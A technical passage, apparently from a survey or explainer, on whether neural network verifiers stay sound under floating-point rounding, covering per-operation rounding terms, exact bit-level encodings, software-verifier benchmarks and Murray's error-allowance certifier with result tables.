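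The main part of ξ is γ times the square of A's Frobenius norm, where γ = (1 + u)^p − 1 and p is the number of rows. For 3,072 rows in float64, γ is about 3.4 × 10^−13, so the bound loosens very little. The remaining calculations use exact fractions, but they take far fewer operations than the matrix product.

A second saving comes from using AAᵀ when it is smaller than AᵀA. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, this replaces a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with a 512 × 512 one.

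Computing all the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds on a laptop. For the three image networks, the results agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to within 3.5 parts in 10^11. However, the guarantee about the software is weaker. Murray proved the procedure correct in the Rocq theorem prover, but the program that carries it out is unverified Python. In his tests, the outputs of the program's exact-arithmetic core matched those of the verified certifier exactly.

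### What leading tools assume and what the competition checks

Most leading verifiers use none of these remedies by default. Murray lists alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. These include the tools that came first, fourth, fifth and sixth in the 2026 competition. Marabou's proofs can compensate for this assumption, but only if the user has them checked.

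The competition's scoring discourages wrong answers but doesn't require proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score if its guesses are wrong less than one time in 16. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so an incorrect "true" normally loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

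One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and answers "true" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

The rule on tolerances also affects which answers count as wrong. The table shows the number of wrong answers, including missing counterexamples, for the tools that entered both years.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10^−6 | 2026 |
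|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The two 2025 columns, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show two scorings of the same answers. NNV's error count rose from 0 to 19 only because the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10^−6. The 2026 rules no longer allow this tolerance.

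These counts also include ordinary bugs, so they don't measure how often rounding makes a verifier unsound. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples among them to a last-minute bug.

Two sets of test problems check soundness more directly. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, half of which have a counterexample. These sets can only catch mistakes on the problems they contain. Both competition reports list a longer-term goal of requiring a proof for every "true" answer.

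## Modelling every floating-point operation of the network

Unless a verifier accounts for the rounding in the deployed network, its proof covers only the real-number model, even if the verifier makes no rounding errors itself. The most direct way is to model the program one operation at a time. The verifier can allow for a rounding error in each result, which loosens its bounds, or reproduce the rounding exactly, which so far works only for very small networks.

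### A rounding term for each operation

When a program adds two floating-point numbers, the result is their true sum plus a small, bounded error. A verifier can therefore treat the operation as a real-number addition plus an unknown error from a known interval. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes this as moving from a deterministic semantics over floating-point numbers to a nondeterministic one over the reals. For each input, the model allows a range of results that includes the one the program computes. Working over the reals lets the verifier regroup and cancel terms as in ordinary algebra.

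Miné (2004) developed the rules for analysing avionics software in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*. Each value is a linear expression in the program's variables, with intervals as coefficients. Let δ be 2^−23 for float32 or 2^−10 for float16. This is twice the unit roundoff because the rules cover every IEEE rounding mode, including those that always round up or down.

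- To multiply by a constant, multiply each coefficient by it and then widen the coefficient by δ times its size.
- To add two values, widen every coefficient in both by δ times its size and then add them.

Each operation also adds an error of up to the smallest subnormal number, in case the result is too small for the relative bound to hold. The rules assume that nothing overflows. Miné's analysis checks this separately and reports an error if it can't rule out overflow.

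The neuron 2·x1 − 3·x2 from the previous section, with both inputs between 0 and 1, can be run in float16, where δ is about 0.00098.

| Operation | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply x1 by 2 | 2 ± 0.00195 | |
| Multiply x2 by −3 | | −3 ± 0.00293 |
| Add the products | 2 ± 0.00391 | −3 ± 0.00586 |

The rounding terms widen this neuron's real-number range from [−3, 2] to [−3.0059, 2.0039]. A ReLU adds no rounding error, since it returns either its input or zero, but the wider range still affects the bounds on its output. If the ReLU's input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the usual upper bound on its output is the line u(a − l)/(u − l). At a = 0, this bound is 1.2 for the real-number range and 1.2023 for the wider one.

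The error bounds add up in long sums because the program rounds the running total after every addition. Consider a first-layer neuron of the digit classifier specified earlier, with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than 0.05. The first product goes through 784 additions and the last through one. In float32, the error bounds for the products add up to about 0.0018, hundreds of times the earlier estimate for a single rounding error. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case.

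### Rounding terms in DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly

DeepZ and DeepPoly are bound-propagation verifiers that apply this idea to neural networks. DeepZ writes each neuron's value as a central value plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, and it represents rounding error in the same way. For each neuron, DeepPoly keeps constant lower and upper bounds, as well as lower and upper bounds that are linear expressions in earlier neurons.

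DeepPoly gets tight bounds by *backsubstitution*. It expresses a neuron in terms of the neurons in the previous layer and inserts their lowest and highest values to get a first bound. It then replaces those neurons with their own linear bounds, which refer to the layer before that, and computes another bound. It repeats this back to the input and keeps the tightest bound.

Backsubstitution is powerful because it lets terms from different layers cancel, but the deployed program never performs that cancellation. Suppose one neuron computes h = x + 2^24 in float32, with x between 0.5 and 1, and the next computes y = h − 2^24. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = x, which seems to put y between 0.5 and 1. But the program returns 0 for every such x, because x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24.

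Miné's rules reveal the mistake because they allow for an error of about 2 in the first addition and about 4 in the subtraction, which widens the range for y to roughly −5.5 to 7, a range that includes 0. Rounding the verifier's own calculations outward would not reveal it, since 2^24 − 2^24 is exactly 0.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors. For n layers of up to N neurons, backsubstitution takes on the order of n²·N³ operations, mostly in matrix products. GPUPoly performs these operations in interval arithmetic and so could not use existing matrix libraries. Müller and colleagues wrote their own routines, which also skip the many zero coefficients in convolutional layers. GPUPoly proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in 34.5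 milliseconds.

Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly covers every result that different rounding modes and execution orders could produce. Murray explains that GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error to each product in its analysis, and that these allowances compound with the network's depth and width. In his float32 tests, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on several networks as a result.

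### Rounding terms in a MILP

The same intervals can be used in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present the verifier FMIPVerify in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. It first replaces the floating-point network with a network over the reals whose operations return intervals wide enough to include the rounding error. It then encodes this interval network exactly as a MILP and checks its robustness.

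An interval coefficient fits easily into linear constraints when the variable it multiplies can't be negative, as with pixel values and ReLU outputs. For the float16 neuron above, the solver could introduce a variable for each product:

1.99609·x1 ≤ p1 ≤ 2.00391·x1

−3.00586·x2 ≤ p2 ≤ −2.99414·x2

The neuron's value is p1 + p2, and the following ReLU gets its usual variable that is either 0 or 1. When the solver minimizes the margin, it chooses the worst inputs and the worst rounding errors together. (The tiny constants for subnormals would widen the limits slightly.)

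The encoding is exact for the interval network, so this stage avoids the looseness that DeepPoly adds at each ReLU. The method can still reject a robust network, because the solver may pick a combination of rounding errors that the program never makes. Running the program on the input the solver returns shows whether the counterexample is real.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than complete methods such as MIPVerify, but they tested it on small networks. According to Murray, these networks classified MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and were about a tenth the size of the networks in his own tests, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

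Even if a MILP models the network's rounding correctly, the solver's approximate minimum can be wrong by more than that rounding. A float32 rounding error in a sum near 1 is at most 6 × 10^−8, well below Gurobi's default tolerances of 10^−6. The safe bounds from the previous section address the solver's error.

### When the order of addition is unknown

The verifier can cover the network's rounding more simply than by writing linear expressions if it runs the network's own operations on intervals, rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that this is sound for the deployed sum if the verifier follows the program's order of operations.

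If the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, its interval for a sum also contains the program's rounded result, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. When the program's two operands lie inside their intervals, their exact sum lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. Rounding that exact sum can't move it below the verifier's lower bound or above its upper bound. The same argument then applies to the next addition.

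Miné points out that the verifier may use a less precise number format than the program but not a more precise one. For example, an interval verifier working in float64 computes 2^24 + 1 exactly, so its interval excludes the float32 program's result of 2^24.

The guarantee fails if the order is unknown or varies. Szasz (2025) illustrates this with the float64 numbers 2^53, 1 and 1:

| Order | Computed result | Interval bounds |
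|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 to 2^53 + 2 |

Suppose the verifier adds the two 1s first and the program adds them last. The verifier's interval contains only 2^53 + 2, which is the correct real-number sum, but the program returns 2^53.

Sorting the terms before adding them doesn't help, because under any sorting rule, some sum will give the verifier an interval that misses a result the program could return. Starting with the smallest terms is usually more accurate, but in this example it produces the interval that misses the program's result. Starting with the largest would work here, but it fails for 2^24, −2^24 and 1 in float32. The two large terms cancel first, so the interval contains only 1, while a program that computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 returns 0.

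Miné's rounding terms cover the results of more summation orders than plain intervals do, because they depend on the size of the numbers being added, not on their sum. For 2^24, −2^24 and 1, they allow an error of about 4 even when the large terms cancel first, so the range includes 0. But a verifier that models one order can still miss the result of another.

A verifier might have to bound the sum of 64 float32 terms: 2^24, then sixty-two 1s, then −2^24. If it assumes that the program adds the terms in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each large term goes through six additions. The verifier allows an error of about 2 per large term at each addition, or about 24 in total, and concludes that the computed sum lies between 38 and 86. But a program that adds from left to right loses every 1 to rounding and returns 0.

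A verifier can cover every order of summation by allowing each of the n terms the rounding error of n − 1 additions, the most that any term can go through. With 64 terms, the range becomes roughly −190 to 314. This bound is sound and quick to compute, but very loose. GPUPoly's claim to cover all orders depends on its error allowances being large enough in this sense.

To get the tightest sound bounds, a verifier would have to find the orders of operations that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues conjecture that this is computationally hard. The huge number of possible orders doesn't prove it, because a method might not need to try them all. They have proved that intervals are guaranteed to contain the program's result if they are computed in the order the program uses, but not if they are computed in another order.

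This also helps explain why Szasz and Murray disagree about existing tools. Szasz states that no existing neural network verifier is floating-point sound, while Murray lists DeepZ, DeepPoly and FMIPVerify among the tools that are sound for the network's floating-point execution. Murray's description is reasonable when the specification fixes the number format and requires the program to round each operation separately. Szasz's statement is a fair warning about certificates that do not specify the execution environment.

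### Checking the program bit by bit

A verifier can model rounding exactly instead of bounding it. SMT solvers have a standard theory of floating-point arithmetic, in which a variable stands for a float32 number instead of a real number. Each operation has a rounding mode and returns the result IEEE 754 requires, including infinities and NaN. The verifier writes the network's operations in this theory, in the order the program performs them. This encoding involves no approximation, so a proof holds for the deployed network.

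Jia and Rinard note that SMT solvers can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but that SMT-based verifiers for neural networks don't, for efficiency. The usual way to model it exactly is to turn the problem into a Boolean circuit. Each float32 number becomes 32 true-or-false variables, and each operation becomes a group of logic gates. A SAT solver then searches for values of these variables that violate the property being verified.

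Multiplication needs an especially large circuit. To multiply the three-bit significands 101 and 011 (5 and 3), the circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes nine gates. The result is three rows of bits, one for each bit of the second number, and further gates add the shifted rows to get 1111 (15). If the format has only three bits of precision, it can represent 14 and 16 but not 15, which lies halfway between them. More gates must detect the tie and choose 16, whose significand is even.

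For the 24-bit significands of float32, the first step of a multiplication takes 24 × 24 = 576 gates. The digit classifier performs 25,408 multiplications, so it would need about 14.6 million gates before adding any rows together. Since the weights are fixed, the solver can drop every row that corresponds to a zero bit in a weight, but the circuit is still very large. Addition also takes many gates, because the circuit has to align the two numbers by a distance that depends on their exponents, then add, realign and round.

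The gate-level encoding is large, and its structure also makes it hard to solve. Carries in the additions link each bit of the result to many bits of the input, so the solver can deduce little about the output from a few fixed input bits. A solver for real arithmetic can use the fact that a product with a positive weight increases with its input, but this fact is not explicit at the level of gates.

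*Software verifiers* can already do this kind of reasoning for C programs. Tools such as CBMC and ESBMC unroll a program's loops and translate the result into a formula for a solver. QNNVerifier brought this approach to neural networks. Murray describes it as translating a network into C and passing the program to a software verifier that accounts for floating-point arithmetic.

### How well software verifiers handle neural networks

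Manino and colleagues built a benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, to test whether these tools give correct answers on neural network code. It contains 912 tasks, each a self-contained C program with a property to check. In one simple task, the program takes an arbitrary float32 number that is zero or negative, applies a ReLU, and calls an error function if the result isn't zero. The verifier must determine whether the program can ever reach that call. The property holds in 450 tasks and fails in 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right on only about half the tasks.

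The tasks range from single functions to whole networks. The last column below gives the share of tasks that the average tool solved correctly.

| Category | Tasks | Source of the correct answers | Solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | Construction of the task | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | Exhaustive testing | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | Exhaustive testing | 16% |
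| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | Construction of the task | 9.8% |
| Logic puzzles encoded as ReLU networks | 96 | Construction of the task | 7.6% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | Exhaustive testing | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns | 80 | Construction of the task | 5.9% |
| Control networks from reinforcement learning | 296 | Neural network verification competition | 3% |
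| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | Neural network verification competition | 0% |

A function of one float32 number can be tested exhaustively because it has only about four billion possible inputs. For the competition networks, Manino and colleagues converted the ONNX files to C and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C program, so they dropped both properties. They had no similar check for the 125 competition properties that should hold, so they had to rely on verifiers that reason about the real-number model. Some of those answers could be wrong for the C program.

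The same doubt may apply to a few of the Hopfield answers. They rely on the network's output never falling when an input rises, but half of those networks use SoftSign, which in float32 can fall slightly as its input rises.

Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly said the property holds | Wrongly said it fails | Out of time | Out of memory | Unknown or error |
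|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 482 | 58 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 109 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 |

CBMC's errors include timeouts, because it reports an error code when it runs out of time. On average, the tools were right on 11% of tasks and wrong on 3%.

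PeSCo's 10 errors, all on the logic-puzzle networks, are the worst in the table for someone who needs a guarantee, because they are false certificates. The 215 false alarms from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer are less dangerous, and a user can often expose one by running the program on the reported counterexample. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC has the best record. Everyone on the research team also works on ESBMC, but they ran its competition version unchanged.

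Many of the false alarms involve functions such as the exponential, whose code is in the C mathematical library, not the program. A verifier without that code has to make assumptions about what the function returns. Of the 912 tasks, 180 call such functions, and Manino and colleagues ran these again with the functions' code from MUSL or CORE-MATH included.

When the MUSL library was included, CBMC and Pinaka lost almost all their wrong answers on these tasks and kept nearly all their correct ones. CBMC's definite answers fell from 169 to 57, and Pinaka's from 127 to 58. CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more tasks than before, but most of their new answers were wrong. ESBMC answered somewhat fewer, probably because it had more code to analyse. Including the library doesn't make an unreliable tool reliable, but it is still the right choice for a guarantee, since the proof then covers the code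 that will run.

The largest network in the benchmark, one of the logic puzzles, has 144 inputs, 1,152 hidden neurons and about 170,000 parameters. It is larger than the tools' practical limit, which Manino and colleagues put at around the size of the competition networks (64 to 512 neurons). They note that verifiers for the real-number model can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

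Counterexamples can be found for larger networks than proofs can. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 tasks on networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Ten of the 16 involved the narrowest networks, which have at most 77 parameters, and the other six, on wider networks, all produced counterexamples. The digit classifier has 25,450 parameters, so an exact proof of its robustness is far beyond what ESBMC managed in these tasks.

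ESBMC has not improved steadily with each release. When Manino and colleagues ran its older releases on the benchmark, they found a jump in "safe" answers around 2022 and 2023, many of them wrong. A bug in an unrelated part of the tool caused this, and nobody had noticed it until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 release removed all 295 wrong answers. The 2025 release solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 release solved 114 with no errors.

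Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch and bound and linear bounds, which the best real-number verifiers use, to floating-point programs. Such a verifier could use rounding terms to check most of a network quickly, and use exact reasoning only for the few cases where the bounds are too loose.

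## Adding a rounding-error allowance to a real-number certificate

A verifier can also leave rounding out of its proof and account for it afterwards. It proves a lower bound on the margin in the real-number model, works out the most that rounding could change the margin anywhere in the region, and issues a certificate only if the bound is larger than that change. This rounding allowance is calculated from the weights, the region and the number format, unlike the fixed thresholds that Jia and Rinard objected to.

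The calculation can be short because all the rounding in a ReLU network happens in weighted sums, and numerical analysts have long had a simple bound for those.

### A bound for every summation order

Suppose a program computes w1·x1 + … + wn·xn. It rounds each product once, and each addition a product then passes through multiplies it by another factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The whole sum takes only n − 1 additions, so no product can pass through more than that, however the program groups the terms. Each product therefore picks up at most n factors:

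computed sum = Σ w_i·x_i·(1 + θ_i), where |θ_i| ≤ γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1.

The error of the sum is at most γ_n times Σ|w_i·x_i|, the sum of the products' absolute values.

The earlier float32 example adds 2^24, sixty-two 1s and −2^24. The absolute values of these terms add up to about 2^25 and γ_64 is about 64 × 2^−24, so the rounding error is at most about 128. The exact sum is 62, so the computed sum must lie between about −66 and 190. This range includes 0, the result of left-to-right addition, which a verifier that assumed pairwise addition had missed.

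Textbooks usually give γ_n as nu/(1 − nu), which requires nu < 1. Murray, whose certifier is the main example of this approach, uses the exact form, which is valid for any length and precision but can still be too large to be useful.

### Which execution environments the bound covers

Because γ_n doesn't depend on the order of addition, one certificate still holds when a change in batch size, thread timing or vector width only regroups the sums. Murray's machine-checked proof assumes left-to-right addition, so the claim for other orders rests on the textbook argument above, which is short enough to check by hand.

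A fused multiply-add rounds once, while separate multiply and add instructions round twice, so the same count of roundings should cover it. Murray, however, leaves fused operations to future work. For rounding modes that always round up or always round down, 2u replaces u.

The bound does not carry over to a less precise format. If a certificate uses the float32 value of u but the program computes in float16, each rounding error can be 8,192 times larger than the certificate allows.

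It doesn't cover Winograd convolution either, because that method adds up different quantities. In the earlier example, the only nonzero product is 1, so γ_3 allows an error of about 0.0000002. Winograd returned 0.5 instead of 1, an error almost three million times larger.

The error allowance needs a small extra constant for each product to cover subnormal results. If the runtime flushes subnormals to zero, the constant is larger and applies to additions too. Murray shows that using the larger constants gives a certificate valid for both kinds of runtime, with negligible effect in float32. The machine-checked proof does not yet include this extension.

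Overflow has to be ruled out separately, since the formula is meaningless once a value becomes infinite.

### From one sum to a whole network

Murray's certificate starts from the test described earlier, margin > L × ε, where L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. Such a limit can't be found directly for the deployed network, because a floating-point network's output moves in jumps and so is not a Lipschitz function.

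Suppose a float32 program computes x + 2^24. At x = 1, the exact result is halfway between two float32 numbers, and the program returns 2^24. At the next float32 input, 1 + 2^−23, it returns 2^24 + 2. The output changes by 2 when the input changes by about 0.0000001, so the slope between these inputs is about 17 million, while the real function has a slope of 1. One could search the finitely many float32 inputs for the steepest such jump, but the resulting L would be too large to certify anything.

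The proof therefore starts with the computed margin at the given input x and bounds the real margin there. It then uses L to bound the real margin at another input x′, and from that bounds the computed margin at x′. The first and last steps each need a bound on the rounding error.

For each layer, the certifier calculates two numbers that hold for every input in the region. The first, r, is an upper bound on the length of the layer's exact output vector. The second, D, is an upper bound on the distance between that vector and the one the program computes. In a ReLU network,

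r_0 = ‖x‖ + ε and r_l = ‖W_l‖·r_(l−1) + ‖b_l‖

D_0 = 0 and D_l = α_l·D_(l−1) + β_l.

Here W_l holds the layer's weights, b_l its biases, and ‖W_l‖ is the spectral norm, which the certifier bounds by Gram iteration. D starts at zero because the program receives x exactly. The two coefficients are

α_l = ‖W_l‖ + κ·‖|W_l|‖

β_l = κ·‖|W_l|‖·r_(l−1) + u·‖b_l‖, plus the tiny subnormal term.

The first is the most the layer can magnify an incoming error, and the second is the new error it adds. |W_l| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Its norm appears because the rounding errors of two products can add up even when the products cancel. For a layer with n inputs, κ equals γ_(n+1), where the extra 1 accounts for the rounding when the bias is added.

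These formulas assume that the program adds the bias last. The Raspberry Pi program specified earlier starts from the bias, so the bias goes through all n additions and its term should be γ_n·‖b_l‖.

The overflow check uses the same quantities. The computed input to layer l has length at most r_(l−1) + D_(l−1). Multiplying this bound by the length of the longest row of W_l gives S, an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of the products in any neuron. No overflow can occur in the layer if S(1 + γ_n), plus the largest bias and the subnormal term, is below the format's largest finite number. A layer's error bound is valid only if the layer does not overflow, and the next layer's overflow check needs that error bound, so the certifier alternates between the two from the first layer to the last.

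In the last layer only the margin matters. For the predicted class c and a competitor j, rounding can change the margin by at most

E = α·D_(L−1) + β,

where L − 1 is the last hidden layer. The main part of α is the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. The main part of β is κ·r_(L−1) times the length of |row c| + |row j|. The absolute values are added because the program rounds the two scores separately.

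The certifier computes E twice. E_ctr is for the given input alone, so it starts from r_0 = ‖x‖. E_ball is for the whole region and starts from ‖x‖ + ε. For any x′ in the region,

computed margin at x′ ≥ real margin at x′ − E_ball

≥ real margin at x − L·ε − E_ball

≥ computed margin at x − E_ctr − L·ε − E_ball.

If the last line is above zero for every competing class, the certificate is sound for the deployed network. The margin here is the exact difference between two computed scores. The program only compares the scores, so no subtraction can lose a small difference.

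Murray developed the proofs with ChatGPT and formalized them in the Rocq theorem prover with Claude Code. Since Rocq checks each step, a sceptical reader needs to audit only the definitions, the theorem statements and the assumptions, which include some standard facts about spectral norms.

The choice of distance is a bigger obstacle for someone with a specification to meet. This certificate uses Euclidean distance, whereas the Raspberry Pi specification lets each of 784 pixels change by up to 8 levels. A Euclidean ball containing all those images needs a radius of about 0.88, almost three times the 0.3 used for MNIST. A version for per-pixel changes remains future work.

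### A two-layer example

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, and runs in float32. The hidden neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, each followed by a ReLU. The two hidden values are the class scores, and there are no biases.

At x = (0.75, 1) the hidden values are 1.75 and 0, so the margin is 1.75. The first layer's spectral norm is √2. The last layer's rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ by (1, −1), which also has length √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. With ε = 0.25, the real-number test passes because the margin of 1.75 is greater than Lε = 0.5.

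The allowance uses κ = γ_3, which is about 3u. Removing the minus sign from the first layer gives a matrix of four 1s, whose norm is 2. The input has length 1.25, and the longest input in the region has length 1.5.

| | At x | Over the region |
|---|---|---|
| r_0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| D_1 = 3u × 2 × r_0 | 7.5u | 9u |
| r_1 = √2 × r_0 | 1.77 | 2.12 |
| New error in the last layer, 3u × √2 × r_1 | 7.5u | 9u |
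| E = √2 × D_1 + new error | 18.1u | 21.7u |

The two allowances add up to 39.8u, or about 0.0000024. The certificate holds because 1.75 − 0.5 − 0.0000024 is above zero. The program makes no rounding error at x itself, since 0.75 + 1 is exact in float32, but the bound includes an allowance for one because it has to cover every input.

If someone altered this network as Murray altered the MNIST classifier, adding 3 million to both hidden neurons and subtracting it from the scores, L would not change. But r_1 would rise to about 4.2 million and the total allowance to about 3.6. The margin at x would be only 2, so the certifier would not certify the network at x.

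Even in float16 the allowance for the unaltered network would be only about 0.02. Real networks have much longer sums, and γ_n grows with their length:

| Format | n = 128 | n = 784 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.4 × 10^−14 | 8.7 × 10^−14 | 3.4 × 10^−13 |
| float32 | 7.6 × 10^−6 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | 1.8 × 10^−4 |
| float16 | 0.064 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| bfloat16 | 0.65 | 20 | 159,000 |

The lengths match a typical hidden layer in Murray's image networks, an MNIST image, and a CIFAR-10 image. γ_n is roughly proportional to n up to about nu = 1, and grows exponentially beyond that. The certifier does not certify any network with a layer in the exponential range.

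### Using float64 measurements

The worst-case numbers r and D can be far larger than anything that occurs when the network runs. Before deployment, a developer can also run the network in float64, and Murray uses such a run in two ways.

The simpler variant improves only E_ctr. The certifier runs the network on x in float32 and float64, measures the distance between the two outputs of the last hidden layer, and adds the tiny worst-case error bound for the float64 run. By the triangle inequality, this sum bounds the distance between the float32 output and the real-number model's output at that layer, so it can replace D. Both runs use the same network because float64 represents every float32 weight exactly.

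E_ball must cover every input in the region, and the certifier can't measure them all. The second variant therefore takes the length of each layer's output in the float64 run and adds ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, since the output can move at most that far within the region. This sum, plus a small allowance for the float64 run's own error, replaces r. The rounding errors are still worst-case, but the certifier calculates them for vectors of a realistic length.

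These measurements concern only x, and a proof extends them to the region, so they can support a certificate, unlike the measured tolerances that Yao and colleagues use. The certificate still covers every summation order, provided the measured distance and the margin at x come from the same float32 run.

### How many certificates survive

Murray tested the method in float32 on six networks. The new tasks are HIGGS and EMNIST. In HIGGS, the network predicts from 28 measurements whether a particle collision produced a Higgs boson. EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

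| Network | Radius | Real-number model | With worst-case allowance | With measured E_ctr | With measured lengths too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.62 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.80 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 30.14 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 78.21 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.59 | 85.66 |
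| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 75.80 | 76.24 |

With the worst-case allowance, five of the six networks lose between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points, and the CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2. Using the measurements recovers about half of those 27.2 points.

Murray attributes the larger loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the input compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the margin required by the real-number test grows with ε. The longest input in the region is typically 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST. As a result, the average allowance is 1.09 times the average L × ε for CIFAR-10, but only 0.08 times for EMNIST. Network depth and layer width don't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 points.

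That explanation is probably right but incomplete. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an EMNIST image has 784, so the first layer's sums are also about four times as long, which makes γ_n about four times as large there. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Width by itself has a moderate effect. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss from the worst-case allowance rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. With both kinds of measurement, the loss never exceeded 1.4 points.

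In float64, adding the allowance did not remove any certificates on any network, so a developer who can deploy in float64 gets a guarantee that covers the program as it runs. The allowance is still needed in float64, because Murray's search also found false certificates for float64 networks.

Certification is fast enough for routine use. The one-off calculation of the norms took between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes. Certifying each input then took between 2 and 17 milliseconds on a laptop.

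### Comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly is the main alternative for networks of this size. It is part of ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich, and has two settings that account for the network's rounding. One certifies float64 networks using float64 calculations, and the other certifies float32 networks using float32 calculations. The float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, partly because GPUPoly rounds all its own float32 calculations outward and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

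Comparing against that setting would have been unfair, so Murray built a more favourable one. It keeps GPUPoly's float64 calculations but widens each product by the rounding error of a float32 multiplication. It doesn't account for the full float32 error of additions or for any error from rounding the input, so it isn't sound for a float32 network, and its results overstate what a sound version could certify.

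GPUPoly also had a smaller region to cover. It limits the change to each pixel, so Murray set that limit to the Euclidean radius divided by the square root of the number of inputs, which gives a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly.

| Network | Murray, real-number | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real-number | GPUPoly, favourable float32 | GPUPoly, float32 as shipped |
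|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

In the CIFAR-10 row, GPUPoly's bounds are better in the real-number model, but allowing for rounding error at each product removes over nine tenths of its certificates. Murray's allowance is a single amount subtracted from the margin at the end, and it grows through the layers only as fast as the spectral norms. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, even with the favourable setting.

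The real-number columns are less informative about the two methods in general. All these networks were trained to have a large margin relative to L × ε, which Murray's test requires. Without such training, L could be so large that the test certifies little even before any allowance for rounding.

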